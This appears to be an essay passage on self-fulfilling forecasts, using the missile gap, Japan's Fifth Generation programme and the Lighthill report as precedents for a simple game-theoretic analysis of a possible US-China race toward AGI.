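In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles by mid-1960 to mid-1961 (CIA, *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, 1970). In February 1960 the agencies were still projecting 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. After obtaining much better information, they lowered their estimate to 10 to 25 in September 1961 (U.S. State Department, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, 1961). Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the true number at four.

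The United States had never been behind. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that the country had at least as many deployed ICBMs as the Soviet Union throughout the period.

The analysts could not watch most Soviet territory, so they decided that missile sites might exist even where they had no evidence of them. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but defence planners needed some. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made matters worse by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

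John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Within days of becoming president in January 1961, he ordered faster work on the submarine-launched Polaris and on "our entire missile program" (U.S. Naval Institute, 1961). His administration proposed adding $2.0 billion, or about 5%, to the $41.8 billion defence budget he had inherited for the next fiscal year, though not all of the increase was for missiles (U.S. State Department). Time reported that $1.8 billion would go to doubling the production of Polaris submarines, so that 29 would be afloat by 1964 instead of 1967. By 1967 the country had 1,000 Minuteman launchers on land and 656 Polaris launchers at sea, according to *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech by Defence Secretary McNamara (1967).

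The dates make it hard to blame the whole build-up on a false forecast. In early February 1961 Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, told reporters that there was a gap, "but it's in our favor", as he recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*. Kennedy sent Congress his defence budget message seven weeks later. In December 1962, more than a year after the agencies had corrected their estimates, McNamara advised Kennedy to take the official requirement for strategic forces "and double it and buy it" (Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction*, 2014). The false belief probably helped to start the build-up, but a more general fear of having too few weapons kept it going.

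The forecast of a Soviet lead did not come true, since the American build-up widened America's lead, but the expectation of an arms race may have brought one about. By 1967 McNamara thought that each side's weapons programmes triggered the other's. Harold Brown, a later defence secretary, thought the Soviets built up their forces regardless of what America did. The September 1961 estimate gives Brown some support, because it concluded that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. But the same agencies had just been badly wrong about how quickly those leaders would build them.

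### Japan's Fifth Generation and the programmes that answered it

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. Many people in America and Britain expected Japan to do in computing what it had done in cars and consumer electronics. Both governments responded within about a year.

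| Programme | Years | Approximate cost | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | ¥50 billion ($400 million) | Parallel computers that reason and understand language |
| Strategic Computing Initiative (US) | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | Self-driving military vehicle, pilot's assistant, battle management |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1983–1988 | £350 million, of which £200 million was public money | Better chips, software, interfaces and knowledge-based systems |

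The United States thus spent about two and a half times what the project it feared cost. It also had other reasons to spend the money. The Defense Department wanted the vehicle and the pilot's assistant for their own sake, and the Reagan administration was increasing military spending anyway. The British programme was a more direct response to Japan.

All three fell short of their aims. Japan's researchers built working parallel computers, but commercial machines improved so quickly that hardly anyone needed the special ones. The American vehicle drove itself slowly along roads under test conditions, which was far less than the army wanted. Alvey brought British universities and companies closer together but did not make the country's computer industry competitive.

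The forecast of a Japanese lead therefore started a race, but the race did not produce the technology. As in the investment example, the three governments were spending at the five-year rate on something that required far more money and methods nobody had yet invented. The disappointment then contributed to a collapse in AI funding in the late 1980s. An overoptimistic forecast can speed up a field for several years and then slow it down, so its total effect on progress may be close to zero or even negative.

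### The Lighthill report and the cost of pessimism

Pessimism had already affected AI research in Britain. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill to review AI and published his report in 1973. Lighthill saw value in industrial automation and in using computers to study the brain, but very little in general-purpose robots. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten options at each step, a five-step problem has 100,000 possible sequences, while a 20-step problem has 100 billion billion. A program that can solve the five-step problem by searching through the sequences therefore can't solve the 20-step problem the same way.

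The council cut its support, and AI research survived at only a few British universities. Someone looking at British AI in 1980 could easily have concluded that Lighthill had been right.

Lighthill may well have been right about the 1970s. American researchers also made slow progress, although he had no authority over their budgets. The Defense Department did cut its AI funding in the same decade, but for its own reasons. Computers were so weak that more British money would probably not have changed much. The British cuts had more effect on where later progress happened. Geoffrey Hinton, who took his doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s, had trouble finding funding in Britain and moved to America, where he helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI. In 1983 Britain was spending heavily through the Alvey programme to rebuild expertise it had let go ten years before.

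### A race that neither side wants

The missile gap and the Fifth Generation are reasons to ask whether the United States and China are racing partly because each thinks the other is. The commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, for example, believed that China was trying to build AGI too, though there was little public evidence of this.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyses the competition with several mathematical games. A simpler game shows how a false belief could start a race. Each country either races or restrains itself, and the table gives invented values for each outcome, with the American value first.

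| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **US races** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both countries prefer mutual restraint, because a race makes accidents more likely. But a country that holds back while the other races gets nothing. Let *q* be the probability American officials assign to China racing. Restraint is then worth 10(1 − *q*) on average to the United States, and racing is worth 8(1 − *q*) + 4*q*. Restraint is better only if *q* is below one third.

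Suppose China is restraining itself, but American officials put *q* at 50%. They expect 5 from restraint and 6 from racing, so they race. Chinese officials see this and race too, since 4 is better than 0. Each country ends up with 4 instead of 10. The Americans then see China racing and conclude that they were right to worry, which is the misunderstanding in Biggs's definition. If they had put *q* at 20%, they would have held back, and China would have had no reason to race.

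A country's beliefs about what the other side will do affect its choice only for some values in the table. If racing alone were worth 12, because the winner would gain permanent dominance, each country would race even if it was certain that the other would not. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that this expectation of an overwhelming, lasting advantage drives an all-out race. If instead a two-way race were so dangerous that it was worth −2 to each side, and the table's other values stayed the same, restraint would be best whatever the other side did. Two officials can therefore agree about China's intentions and still disagree about racing, because they disagree about how much superintelligence would benefit its owner or harm everyone.

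Frelinger and Mueller propose making the country more resilient, partly to deter conflict over AI. In the game, resilience would raise the value of holding back while the other side races. If that value rose from 0 to 3, holding back would be the better choice for any *q* below two thirds, and the officials who put *q* at 50% would no longer start a race by mistake.

### Isn't the rivalry real?

People who favour racing can reply that China is a serious competitor, with capable AI companies and a government that wants to lead in technology. They can add that it is also dangerous to trust wrongly in the other side's restraint. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme. In the game, a country that restrains itself when it sees a 50% chance that the other will do the same has an even chance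 of getting the worst result in the table.

This is a good argument against holding back because of doubt alone, but a weaker one for an all-out race. Racing on a 50% guess is also a gamble, with an even chance of ruining a situation worth 10 to both sides. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) recommends preparing for bad outcomes whatever one expects of the technology, and much of that preparation can be done without appearing to the other side to be racing. China can also be a rival, competing hard to sell AI and spread it through its economy, without trying to build superintelligence first, just as the Soviet Union was a real enemy in 1961 even though it had very few ICBMs.

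Better information can change the best choice. If officials start with *q* at 50%, and their monitoring would detect a Chinese race 80% of the time with no false alarms, finding nothing lowers *q* to about 17%, well below the threshold of one third. If the monitoring would detect only 40% of races, finding nothing lowers *q* to just 37.5%, and racing is still the better choice. Until 1961, the missile analysts' monitoring was also too weak for finding nothing to change the best choice. For AI, satellites can find large data centres fairly easily, but they can't show what anyone is training inside.

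### How to tell a correct forecast from one that made itself correct

A forecast of when AI will reach some level depends on how much people will spend and what that spending will achieve. Belief can easily change how much people spend, but it has much less effect on what a given amount of spending achieves, at least for a fixed method. Investors paid for more computing power partly because they believed the scaling laws of 2020, but their belief did not make any given amount of computing power more effective.

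Researchers can test whether a forecast helped bring about its own outcome by estimating what would have happened if spending had stayed on its old path. Suppose someone predicts that models will score 80% on a benchmark in five years, and they do. If the scaling curve gives 60% for the computing power that the old spending would have bought, the extra money accounts for 20 points, and the forecast may have helped to attract it. If the curve gives 79%, the forecaster was right and the extra money made little difference. The calculation will miss part of the effect, because optimism also attracts talented people who invent better methods.

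Forecasts that nobody acts on are useful for comparison. Forecasters could seal some of their predictions until the forecast date has passed, so that investors and officials could not respond to them. The 2022 tournament came fairly close to producing forecasts of this kind, since its participants' low expectations for AI evidently did little to discourage the companies that proved them wrong.

The most useful evidence about the race with China would be dated Chinese documents. If they showed that China began a secret programme to build superintelligence before the American chip controls of 2022, then the fear of a race was justified from the start. If the programme began later, and its planners cited the controls or the proposed Manhattan Project as their reason, that would be strong evidence that American expectations had helped to create it. Such documents may stay secret for decades,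 as the Soviet ones did.

Warnings are easier to check, because some people always ignore them. If organisations that neglected their security after the Mythos Preview announcement suffered many more break-ins than similar ones that fixed their software, then the danger was real, even if the total damage was small.
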